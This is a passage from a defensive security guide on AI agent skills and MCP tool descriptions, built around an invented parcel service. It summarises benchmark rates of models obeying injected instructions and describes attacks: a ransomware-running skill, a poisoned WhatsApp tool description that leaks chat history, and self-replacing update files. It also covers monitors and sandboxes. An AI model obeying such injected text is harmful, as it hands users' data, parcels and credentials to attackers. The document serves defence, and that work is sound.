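In some model families, newer models clearly obey harmful descriptions less often than older ones. In the July 2026 tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, Claude Fable 5 obeyed in 0.4% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and Sonnet 5 in 1.9%. Fable 5's rate excludes runs that its provider's content filter blocked. The older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 obeyed in 12.5% and 14.5% of runs in the same scenarios. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the number of tasks in which an agent both did its job and achieved the attacker's goal. Sonnet 4.6 did both in 17 of 60 tasks, and Sonnet 5 in 2. GPT-5.6-Sol, which finished all 60 tasks, also achieved the attacker's goal in 2.

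Anthropic also describes Sonnet 5 as more resistant to injected instructions than Sonnet 4.6, and reports that Mythos 5, its June 2026 model, had the best result yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Those tests cover injected instructions in general, not skill files specifically.

Mistral's newer large model, by contrast, obeyed more often than its predecessor. In Shaikh and Montaruli's runs, Mistral Large 2 obeyed 21.6% of the time, Large 3 43.7%, and the smaller Ministral 3 14B 34.3%. The rate for OpenAI's coding agent barely changed in Ning and colleagues' single-session tests, from 86.3% with GPT-5.4 to 81.4% with GPT-5.5.

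Success rates also depend on the kind of attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models with three newer ones on web pages that offer tools to agents. Some attacks that relied on a description's wording worked less often on the newer models. The average success rate fell from 74% to 59% for one such attack and from 35% to 17% for another. Attacks on the way pages register their tools still worked at least 94% of the time on average.

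The claim that more capable models are more likely to follow harmful descriptions fit the 2025 results, but it no longer works as a general rule. Training has a large influence on which instructions a model accepts, and capability seems to help it carry them out. Shaikh and Montaruli think differences in developers' safety training most likely explain their results, though they didn't test this. Some of the improvement may be narrower than it looks, because their scenarios drew on published attacks that may have been in newer models' training data.

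### What a low rate would justify

If two models face the same attacks in the same program, a large gap between the rates at which they obey those attacks is a good reason to prefer the model that obeys less often, provided it can also do the work. Someone choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' tool descriptions could reasonably rely on the gap between Opus 4.8 (1.5%) and Nova Pro (49.7%).

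A low rate in one test is much weaker evidence about a different one. The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on who tested it:

| Model | Lower rate | Test | Higher rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% | Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026 | 70.9% | Wang and colleagues, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% | Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026 | 81.4% | Ning and colleagues, June 2026 |
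| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026 | 46.3% | Schmotz and colleagues, always-harmful instructions, February 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | Schmotz and colleagues, always-harmful instructions, February 2026 | 96.1% | Yang and colleagues, August 2026 |

The tests differ in what the agent reads, how the attacks work and what counts as success, and the same model name can refer to different versions. DeepSeek-R1's 3.6% is especially hard to interpret because Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well models did their tasks without an attack. R1 may have resisted the attacks, or it may have used the tools badly.

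A low rate can also result from a weak attack. When Wang and colleagues put instructions from an older benchmark into tool descriptions, Qwen3-8B with reasoning obeyed 0.1% of them, compared with 41.8% of the instructions they wrote themselves. A model that does well on a benchmark can still fail against stronger attacks. GPT-5.2 obeyed 18.3% of the always-harmful instructions in Skill-Inject, but Mecca and colleagues report that a later attack method reached a success rate of 89% against the same model on 25 of the benchmark's tasks.

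The number of attempts also matters. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. Some attack scenarios must therefore have been much easier than others, and an average success rate doesn't show how vulnerable the agent is to the easy ones.

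All these rates apply only when the agent has already encountered a harmful description, so 96% doesn't mean that 96% of skills lead to harm. If 3 in 1,000 skills are malicious and an agent obeys half of the malicious ones it uses, a randomly chosen skill has about a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of doing harm. This estimate is rough because the attacks used in tests aren't a sample of those in circulation, which cover a narrow range, according to *MalSkillBench*.

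A low rate is a reason for the Wrenpost customer to choose a model and to repeat the test whenever the model or the program around it changes. It doesn't justify giving the agent a key that can redirect every parcel when the agent only needs to look one up.

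## Limiting permissions and protecting credentials

Even a model that rarely obeys injected instructions will sometimes obey one, so the Wrenpost customer should limit what the agent can do before the first real call.

### Whose rights a skill uses

An installed skill has no account or permissions of its own, so when the agent follows its instructions or runs its scripts, the user's computer and Wrenpost's server both treat the action as the user's. On an ordinary computer, a bundled script can open any file that the user can. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that an MCP server on the user's machine has the same privileges as the agent's program, so it can open those files too.

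People often grant these rights without realising it, a problem Li and colleagues call a consent gap. Someone who installs a skill approves what its description declares, but the Agent Skills format extends that approval to everything the agent can do, in every later session. In December 2025, security researchers exploited the gap to run real ransomware from a skill. After one approval, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. A skill that can write files can also change the standing instructions that many agents load at startup, and so affect sessions that don't use the skill.

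Some programs add checks that the format doesn't require. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code's standard mode asks the user before running most commands or editing a file. But a user who approves a command that starts a script also approves whatever the script does.

A skill can do more than the user wanted without being malicious. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an action over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task would succeed without it. To check the second condition, they remove the action, run the skill again and see whether it still completes the essential steps and meets the user's goal. The same action can therefore be acceptable for one request and over-privileged for another. For example, redirecting a parcel is over-privileged if the user only asked where the parcel was.

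Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (9.6%) performed over-privileged actions in tasks generated by the researchers' software. One of the paper's examples, deep-work, was supposed to record and chart work sessions on the user's computer, but it also told the agent to send the report, network settings and the user's command history to an outside Telegram account. The 9.6% may include a fair number of false alarms, because the researchers measured their tool's accuracy on 200 skills, half of them over-privileged, a far higher share than on the marketplaces.

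### Why allowed-tools is not a dependable limit

The name of the allowed-tools field suggests a list of the only tools a skill may use. Agent Skills actually defines it as a list of pre-approved tools, and warns that support varies between agents. Suppose the Wrenpost skill's header included this line:

```
allowed-tools: Read WebFetch
```

In Claude Code, the agent could then read files and fetch web pages without asking, until the user's next message. According to Anthropic's documentation, the field adds no restrictions, so every other tool would remain available under the user's ordinary settings. The skill's author sets the field, and Anthropic warns that a skill can give itself broad access this way. Claude Code applies the field to a project's skills even when it runs unattended in a folder the user has never marked as trusted.

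Other programs treat the field differently. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it, so a skill can use any tool the developer's application provides. Willison (2025) called the whole specification "heavily under-specified" and gave this field as an example.

Claude Code also has a disallowed-tools field, which removes tools while a skill is active, but only until the user's next message. It can help a skill's author prevent accidents, but a malicious author would leave it out. The customer's deny rules are more dependable, because a skill file can't override them. A company can also set Claude Code to ignore allowed-tools in its employees' skills.

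### How MCP grants access

For servers reached over the network, MCP can provide a credential that works at only one server and only for certain actions. MCP does this with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing their password. The exchange involves the user, the client, Wrenpost's MCP server and an authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues tokens. Wrenpost could run the authorization server itself or have another company run it.

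The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, explains the same exchange using an assistant that fetches a document from a company's file store. For a parcel lookup, it would go like this:

1. The client calls Wrenpost's MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the address of a metadata file and the scope that the call needs, here parcels:read.
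2. The client reads the file to learn which authorization server issues tokens for Wrenpost. It then fetches that server's metadata and records the server's identifier.
3. The client identifies itself, typically by giving the address of a public document that describes it.
4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the scope it wants and the one MCP server where it will use the token. It also includes a hash of a random secret, a string that can confirm the secret later without revealing it now.
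5. The user logs in and approves the request.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, in most cases, its own identifier. The client stops if the identifier differs from the one it recorded.
7. The client exchanges the code for a token, revealing the secret to prove that it made the original request. A thief who had intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
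8. The client attaches the token to every request. Each time, Wrenpost's server checks that the token is valid, is meant for this server and covers the action.

If the user later asks to redirect the parcel, this token isn't enough, and Wrenpost's server should reply with something like:

```
403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="parcels:redirect"
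```

The client then requests a new token that covers both scopes. This lets the customer put off granting the riskier permission until it is needed. However, the wider token still works after the parcel has been redirected. An injected instruction that arrives before the token expires could make the agent use it to redirect another parcel.

If Wrenpost's server doesn't name a scope in its first refusal, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes, but MCP's security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, along with using catch-all scopes such as "full-access". Authorization is also optional in MCP. Servers on the user's own machine normally skip this exchange and take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts.

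A valid token doesn't show that the user wants a particular call. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth obtains the user's consent once, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a trusted intermediary that misuses its rights for someone else. An agent that obeys an injected instruction is one example. In MCP's documentation, the term mostly refers to a server that connects agents to another company's service.

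Parcelboard, another invented company, runs an MCP server that tracks parcels from many carriers. Wrenpost treats Parcelboard as a single client, no matter whose agent is using it. Once a customer has approved Parcelboard, Wrenpost's authorization server stores that approval and skips the consent screen next time. An attacker could register a client with Parcelboard and trick the customer into opening a link that requests access for that client. Wrenpost would skip the consent screen, and if Parcelboard didn't ask for consent either, the attacker would gain access to the customer's Wrenpost account through Parcelboard.

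The customer approved Parcelboard but not the attacker's client. MCP therefore requires intermediaries like Parcelboard to get the user's consent for each new client. The consent page must name the client, list the scopes and show where the authorization server will send the result.

Under MCP, a server also must not accept a token issued for another server or pass on the token it received from a client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for any other service the server calls. To call Wrenpost, Parcelboard would need a token that Wrenpost's authorization server had issued to Parcelboard.

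If Parcelboard forwarded whatever token an agent sent, Wrenpost's logs could attribute requests to the wrong party, which would make an incident harder to investigate. Someone with a stolen token could also use Parcelboard to extract data from Wrenpost. The danger would be greater if servers commonly accepted one another's tokens, because a malicious server could then use the tokens agents sent it on other servers. Naming the intended server in the token prevents this only if every server checks the name.

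### What the July 2026 version tightened

The July 2026 version requires clients to perform the identifier check in step 6 whenever the authorization server supplies an identifier. Dissanayaka notes that the previous version only encouraged it. The check defends against mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorization server gets a client to hand over a code that an honest server issued. However, authorization servers don't have to supply an identifier. If a server neither supplies one nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the identifier mandatory in a future version.

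According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. The new version discourages an older registration method, in which the authorization server had to store a record for every client, in favor of the public description document in step 3. A server may now prompt the user only while it is handling a request from the client. The announcement says earlier versions only recommended this limit.

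Some of the strongest protections are older. Clients have had to name the intended server since June 2025, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software. Dissanayaka dates the requirement for the secret in steps 4 and 7 to November 2025, but *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the internet company Akamai, attributes it to the July version.

The July version also removed the session identifiers that servers used to identify returning clients, so attackers can no longer steal them. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that this leaves more work to developers. A server that needs to keep track of an unfinished task must now issue its own identifier and check that the right user is presenting it.

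### Tool annotations

An MCP server can label each tool with four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour. If a hint is missing, the client should assume the more dangerous answer.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | How a client might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True | Warn the user before the call |
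| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True | Check the output for untrusted text |

A server can label a tool read-only and then delete files with it. MCP therefore requires clients to distrust such labels, called annotations, unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers.

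Model Context Protocol's maintainers kept the hints about tool behavior because some servers are trusted. A company that runs its own servers can use the hints to decide which calls need confirmation. Software that enforces a company's rules can also combine them with other evidence, for example to block tools that contact outsiders after the agent has read private data. But many servers omit the hints, and most clients trust any server once it is installed. The maintainers accept that a guarantee requires network controls or isolation.

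Their case is sound for a company's own servers. With other servers, a client can safely act on any hint that adds a check, since a false one only causes an extra prompt. But if the client skips a check because of a false hint, the customer could lose a parcel. The Wrenpost customer should therefore keep the confirmation prompt for redirect_delivery, however Wrenpost labels it.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

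An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. Whoever controls the untrusted content can try to make the agent find the private data and send it to them. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP server that read the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the user's computer.

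Reviewing each tool separately doesn't reveal the problem, because none of the tools has to be malicious and they may come from different servers. In the Wrenpost case, a stranger's note on a parcel would be the untrusted content, the user's home folder would hold the private data, and an unrestricted internet connection would be the way out. The customer can break the combination by letting the agent connect only to Wrenpost or by keeping it out of the home folder. The client could also become stricter about outgoing actions once the agent has read untrusted text, which some MCP contributors want to support with new annotations.

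Breaking the combination protects against data theft but not against every harmful action. For example, an injected instruction can still misdirect a parcel if the agent has permission to redirect deliveries.

### Keeping keys away from the model

The first Wrenpost skill file instructed the agent to send the user's key with every request. If the model writes the whole request, the key has to be in its context. An injected instruction could then make the model copy the key into a message, a file or a call to another service. The company that runs the model also receives the key. Anthropic notes that everything Claude reads goes to the provider, even when the agent runs in isolation.

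A safer program adds the key after the model has chosen the call. MCP clients can do this easily, because the client writes the part of the request that carries the token. For a skill, the program can put the key in the environment of the script that contacts Wrenpost. This hides the key from the model but not from the script, and Li and colleagues list theft of credentials from the environment as a threat, so the customer should still read the script and restrict where it can connect.

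Keys can also leak through logs. MCP forbids clients from putting tokens in the query string of a URL, which many systems record. The July version of MCP lets developers copy tool inputs into a request's headers, so network equipment can route traffic without opening the whole message. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that copying a key this way could expose it to every proxy and logging system along the route.

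The use of a stolen token is hard to detect because the thief's requests look legitimate to the server. Tokens with a narrow scope and a short lifetime limit the harm. Giving each agent a separate credential would also let the customer revoke one agent's access without interrupting anything else.

### A permission table for the parcel agent

The table sets out these limits for the Wrenpost agent. The scopes are invented, like the service.

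| Action | Least scope or access it needs | Does a person confirm it? | Worst result if something misleads the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the skill's list of status codes | The skill's own folder, no key | No | The agent misreports a status |
| Look up a parcel | parcels:read, for this customer's parcels | No | An outsider learns what is arriving and when, if the agent has a way to send it |
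| Read a sender's note | parcels:read | No, but the client becomes stricter afterwards | A stranger's instruction affects the agent's later actions |
| Redirect a parcel | parcels:redirect, requested when first needed | Yes, every time, with the parcel number and full address in view | A thief gets the parcel, and the customer can't redirect it again |
| Run a bundled script | An isolated folder and a connection to Wrenpost | Once, after reading the script | Misuse of the Wrenpost key; without isolation, theft or loss of any file the user can open |
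| Get a token | Secure storage that only the client can read | Yes, at login and whenever the scope widens | Someone else uses the account until the token expires or the customer cancels it |

Looking up a parcel and redirecting one need separate scopes because their consequences are different. If Wrenpost issued only all-purpose keys, its server couldn't enforce that separation, and the customer would have to rely on controls on their own machine.

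A person should fill in such a table, since models are poor at it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites one test in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included others it didn't need. In another, models that managed other agents tended to give them too much access to files.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that skills could work like phone apps, which declare permissions that the user must then grant. It finds that current agents offer only limited controls of this kind.

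### Comparing prompts, isolation and checks on each call

Confirmation prompts are the simplest control, but people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in the company's controlled study, researchers showed each of 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, partway through a coding session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

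Anthropic tested its own auto mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks most actions, and found that it caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Results vary between tests. In an earlier Anthropic benchmark, cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, auto mode missed 17% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Anthropic warned that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

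A redirection prompt should work better than the prompts in the study, because it would appear rarely and the customer can recognise a wrong address more easily than a dangerous command, though nobody seems to have measured this. The prompt would have to show the address, which some approval windows would leave out.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, so fewer of its actions need the user's approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox has to restrict both file access and network connections. An agent with open network access could send out a private key, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

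The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands and the programs they start, but MCP servers and the agent's own file tools run outside it. Data that the agent can read can also leak through any permitted connection.

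The third approach is to check each call as the agent makes it. Claude Code compares every call with the user's rules. Rules that deny an action take priority, followed by rules that require the user's approval, then rules that allow the action. The program enforces these rules, so no instruction in the model's context can change them. They work best when they cover a whole tool, because rules that match the details of a command are fragile. A rule against reading a file also doesn't stop a script from opening it, so blocking the script requires a sandbox.

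*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of a stricter approach. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs. When the agent makes a call, SkillGuard identifies the permission it requires, checks that permission against the session's policy, and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. It blocks anything the policy doesn't explicitly permit. For shell commands, a small agent first estimates what the command and its scripts will do.

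On the Skill-Inject benchmark, SkillGuard reduced the success rate of attacks from 36.7% to 18.0% for obviously harmful instructions and from 35.3% to 20.7% for instructions whose harm depends on context. It increased token use by 24.7% on average. Some runs took longer, while others ended sooner because SkillGuard stopped the attack early. Two of the three agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before, and OpenAI's Codex CLI completed slightly fewer. The researchers say that some high-risk permissions need finer limits.

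Wu and colleagues instead rewrote skills in advance so that an over-privileged action would run only if the user's request called for it. This reduced over-privileged actions by 88.6%, and every test task still succeeded. The figure isn't comparable with SkillGuard's, which measures successful attacks. The method can't restrict behaviour that doesn't show up in the skill's files or trial runs.

The Wrenpost customer can combine all three approaches by isolating the script, allowing lookups automatically, and requiring a prompt for each redirection. For a customer who only wants to track parcels, it is simpler to use a token without parcels:redirect, which prevents redirection even if the customer approves a misleading prompt.

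## Controlling changes after a skill is approved

By now the Wrenpost customer has read the skill, tested the agent and narrowed its permissions. That work applies only to the version reviewed. If someone later changes the text, the agent will follow the new version even though nobody has approved it.

Different people control the different parts of what the customer approved:

| What changes | Who can change it | Does keeping the same version of the skill prevent it? |
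|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files, through a new version | The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Yes |
| A tool description | Whoever runs the MCP server | No |
| The text behind a link that the skill tells the agent to read | Whoever controls the linked page | No |

People who keep to one version of a skill can easily overlook the last two rows. The software company Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator of an MCP server can change what it returns without a recorded code change, a review or an automated test.

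### Moltbook's update file

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, used a linked page to replace the skill's own files. Besides its skill file, the site had an update file that agents ran every few hours, unsupervised. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduce the start of it, which gave the agent these steps:

1. Get the current version number of the skill from Moltbook's site.
2. Compare it with the number saved on the user's computer.
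3. If the site has a newer version, download the skill file and the update file, and save them over the local copies.

None of these steps showed the new text to the agent's owner. The next time the agent used Moltbook, it would find the new instructions in the same folder as the ones the owner had approved. The update file also replaced itself, so the site's operator could change how later updates worked.

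Moltbook probably chose this design because the site was new and needed a way to keep its users' agents working while its endpoints changed. But the same channel could have carried any other instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that it essentially allowed the operator to hijack all 1.5 million of the site's users. They don't claim that the operator did so. The number is probably too high, because only agents that kept running the file would have received new instructions, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted about 185,000 active agents.

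Control of such a channel can also pass to someone else. An agent's owner who trusted Matt Schlicht's site in January 2026 would have been trusting Meta, the site's new owner, by April if the agent still ran the file. Anyone who broke into the site would have gained the same influence over the agent.

In Snyk's survey, 2.9% of ClawHub skills (about 116) fetched code or instructions from elsewhere. About 16 of these were confirmed malware, which was 21% of all the confirmed malicious skills. A warning that a skill does this is therefore a good reason to find out what it downloads, but most of the skills that trigger the warning aren't known to be malicious.

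A page that a skill links to can change even if the skill never updates itself. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company AIR changed a page linked from its harmless test skill after scanners had cleared the skill. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has confirmed that figure. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky for this reason.

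### A tool description that changed after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the same problem with a tool description. The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp messages and one they controlled. Their server offered a trivia tool whose description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the server started, it sent a different description containing injected instructions about the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the wrong person.

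Like the researchers' earlier email demonstration, the attack relied only on the description, so isolating the server wouldn't have helped. The user had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name, and most of the message was out of view.

Some clients showed users a tool's original description, but Invariant Labs found that they didn't notify users when it changed. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, traces the problem to clients that record a tool as approved, often by name alone, and don't recheck its full definition. In March 2026, the threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) still reported that clients didn't alert users to such changes. Clients differ and may have improved since, so the Wrenpost customer would need to check their own client.

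### What MCP's caching does and doesn't guarantee

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets an MCP server change its tool list at any time, even before the time limit on a client's stored copy expires. It calls the limit "a freshness hint, not a guarantee".

The server gives the time in milliseconds, in a field named ttlMs. The client treats its copy as fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

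where t_received is the time at which the list arrived. Suppose Wrenpost's server sends its list at 12:00 with a limit of five minutes, and Wrenpost rewrites a description at 12:02. If the user asks about a parcel at 12:04, the client can still use the old description. If the user asks again at 12:06, the client should fetch the list again, and it may then give the model the new description without telling anyone. The caching rules decide when the client looks for new text, but they don't require the user's approval of what it finds.

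Servers can also offer to announce changes, but they don't have to. A server that offers this should notify every subscribed client, and the client must then treat its copy of the list as out of date. A malicious server could offer notices and send none. A notice indicates only that the list has changed, so the client still has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one.

Caching can delay a correction too. If Wrenpost fixes a dangerous description, clients may keep using the old one until their cached copy expires, or for longer if they can't reach the server. A list marked "public" may be stored in a cache that many users share, and all of them could then receive the outdated copy.

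### How often ordinary changes happen

Tools change too often for a client to ask the user about every change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers. Of the tools in the servers' first versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. Presumably, nearly all of this was normal development.

Skills also change often. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the histories of 7,959 skill files from public repositories and found that at least 40% had more than one version. The median gap between versions was under three days. They also compared the first and last versions of 2,608 revised skills and found that 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. The true share may be higher because the software that sorted the changes missed many rules.

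Such edits affect what agents do. Wang and colleagues gave 16 models requests to which a newly added rule applied. The models followed the rule in about 25% of answers with the old version of the skill and 66% with the new one. The effect was smaller for agents that worked through a task in several steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the required action in 62% of tasks with the old version and 81% with the new one. These were harmless rules from real projects, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would obey a malicious edit.

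Deleting a rule matters too, because it reduced compliance by 27 to 33 percentage points in each of eight models. If a new version of the Wrenpost skill left out "Ask the user to confirm the new address before redirecting", a reviewer who looked only for suspicious additions would miss that dangerous change.

Descriptions in the official MCP Registry are more stable. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that about 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. But these are catalogue summaries of at most 100 characters, and a server's tool descriptions can change while its summary stays the same. The 3.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the text that an agent reads will change.

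### Keeping an approval tied to the text

The simplest precaution is to choose a skill that contains everything it needs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to build skills this way and leave updates to the registry. Wrenpost's skill keeps its status codes in a bundled file, which the customer can review along with the rest. If it linked to a web page instead, Wrenpost could change the codes, or add instructions, at any time. But a bundled list goes out of date, so the agent won't recognize a status that Wrenpost introduces next year. The agent should then tell the user it can't interpret the code, which is usually better than following a page that may have changed since the skill was approved.

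The customer can then fix the version, which means installing only the one they reviewed. A version number alone isn't enough, because it is a label that the publisher chooses. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found ClawHub skills with long release histories in which successive versions barely differed, and a publisher could just as easily make a large change under a modest new number. A digest is more dependable because it is computed from the files. The customer's record of the approval might look like this, with the digests shortened:

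```
approved:  2026-12-05
skill:     wrenpost-parcels 1.2
files:     sha256 7c1e...  (every file in the folder)
tools:     sha256 b904...  (names, descriptions, input schemas)
links:     none that the agent follows
```

At each installation, the agent's program should compute the digest of the files it received and refuse them if the digest differs from the one in the record. The digest has to cover the whole folder, not just the main skill file. The customer should also keep the digest from the day of the review, because a registry that serves a new file will normally publish a new digest with it.

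The final step, comparing the code an agent installs with the approved version, is easy to leave out. Many agents now install plugins, which GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes as packages of skills and MCP servers. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports a flaw, disclosed in September 2026, that affected four major coding agents because they didn't make this comparison. A registry can't fully make up for a missing check in the agent, so the customer has to keep the agent up to date. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed Claude Code and Codex, Microsoft had no fix for GitHub Copilot at the time of disclosure, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it.

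Tool descriptions need a separate comparison, each time the client fetches the list. It has to happen before the client gives the list to the model. Three details affect whether the comparison works:

- The client should fetch the whole list at once. Long lists arrive in pages, and Model Context Protocol doesn't guarantee that pages fetched at different times belong to the same version.
- The reviewer should use the same credential as the agent, because a server may offer different tools to callers with different scopes.
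- Both digests must treat spaces and line breaks in the same way. Bharti's scanner at first reported 781 outdated descriptions, but 34 of these were false alarms caused by stray spaces.

An unchanged description doesn't prove that the server still behaves as it did. Wrenpost could leave the description of get_parcel_status alone and start recording every parcel number it receives. The customer has to rely on narrow permissions to protect against that.

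### When to ask for approval again

A digest shows that a skill has changed, but not whether the edit corrected a comma or introduced a new delivery address. If the client asked the user to approve every change, the prompts would soon become routine, and people already approve nearly all routine prompts. It makes more sense to ask again only when the skill's meaning has changed.

Software can't reliably tell which changes those are. Wang and colleagues found that revisions to prose or examples alone hardly affected how well four models followed a skill's existing rules, so it is tempting to let such edits through. But an injected instruction can be written as ordinary prose. A safer method is to hold back every change and show a person only the lines that differ. For the Wrenpost skill, the customer should give fresh approval to any of these:

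- a new tool or input field
- a new script, link or outside address
- a request for another credential or a wider scope
- an instruction about other tools or other services
- the removal of a confirmation or a warning

The customer can accept a spelling correction at a glance. Until they have reviewed the change, the agent can keep using the approved version of the skill. This may not work for a tool description, because the server may no longer accept calls in the old format. If so, the client should switch that tool off until someone has reviewed the new description.

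A registry or a large company has too many listings to watch them all this closely. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most often would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions were about to change, and none of the new arrivals. He recommends comparing digests for every server and rescanning the whole catalogue at regular intervals.

### The cost of delaying a security fix

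Staying on a fixed version of a skill also preserves its weaknesses. About a quarter of listed skills have some security weakness, and a customer who never updates won't get the repair. Going without updates seems to be common. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) studied skills that developers had copied into their own projects and found that 53% received no updates afterwards. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete installed copies either. After the Paperclip clones were taken down, The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* warned that anyone who had installed one still had to delete it by hand.

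Automatic updates solve this problem but recreate the one caused by Moltbook's update file. According to Trent, Claude Code and Codex both updated plugins automatically by default, so the Plugin4Shell flaw could have let an attacker replace a harmless plugin without any action by the user.

Reading most updates a few days late does the Wrenpost customer little harm. In a sample of skill changes that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, 28% added content, 20% followed a change in code or tools, and 18% corrected an error, though not necessarily a security problem.

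If the approved version has a serious weakness, the customer can switch the skill off, cancel its key if the key may have leaked, and review the new version before switching it on again. Meanwhile, someone using a parcel tracker would have to look up deliveries on Wrenpost's website for an afternoon. A company that depends on a skill all day can't wait as long, so it needs someone who can review an urgent fix within hours. If it keeps one approved copy for all its staff, as The Hacker News recommends, a single review covers everyone and the company can remove a withdrawn skill from every machine at once.

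The case for automatic updates is stronger for the agent's own program. Users already trust its maker, and the program contains the checks that the other controls depend on. A customer who had fixed the version of every plugin but ran an old copy of Claude Code would still have been exposed to Plugin4Shell.

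## Establishing which agent is calling a service

Wrenpost has to protect itself too. At three in the morning its server receives a request, with a valid key, to redirect parcel WP-4471 to a new address. Before acting on it, Wrenpost might want answers to four questions:

1. Which account is calling? The key belongs to one of Wrenpost's customers.
2. Which software is calling? It could be Claude Code, OpenClaw or a script that somebody wrote that evening.
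3. On whose behalf? Often this is the account holder, but Parcelboard, the invented tracking company, calls from one account for many people.
4. Is a model or a person acting? The customer may have typed the new address, or an agent may have found it in a sender's note.

Wrenpost won't always need all four answers. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) lists several reasons for identifying agents, including settling who is liable for a mistake, keeping out malicious requests and protecting income from adverts that an agent never sees. Wrenpost needs the second answer to slow down a program that sends too many requests, and the third in a dispute over a stolen parcel.

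### What an API key proves

An API key is enough to answer only the first question, and only while the key stays secret. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that static keys "do not prove identity", since any person or program that has a key can use it.

Passwords are worse in that an agent using a customer's Wrenpost password looks to the server like an ordinary customer logging in. NIST reports that sharing credentials with agents has quickly become common. This practice leaves companies unable to show afterwards who did what, which matters most for payments and health records.

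### The Moltbook exposure

On 31 January 2026, days after Moltbook opened, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that they could read the API key of every agent on the site.

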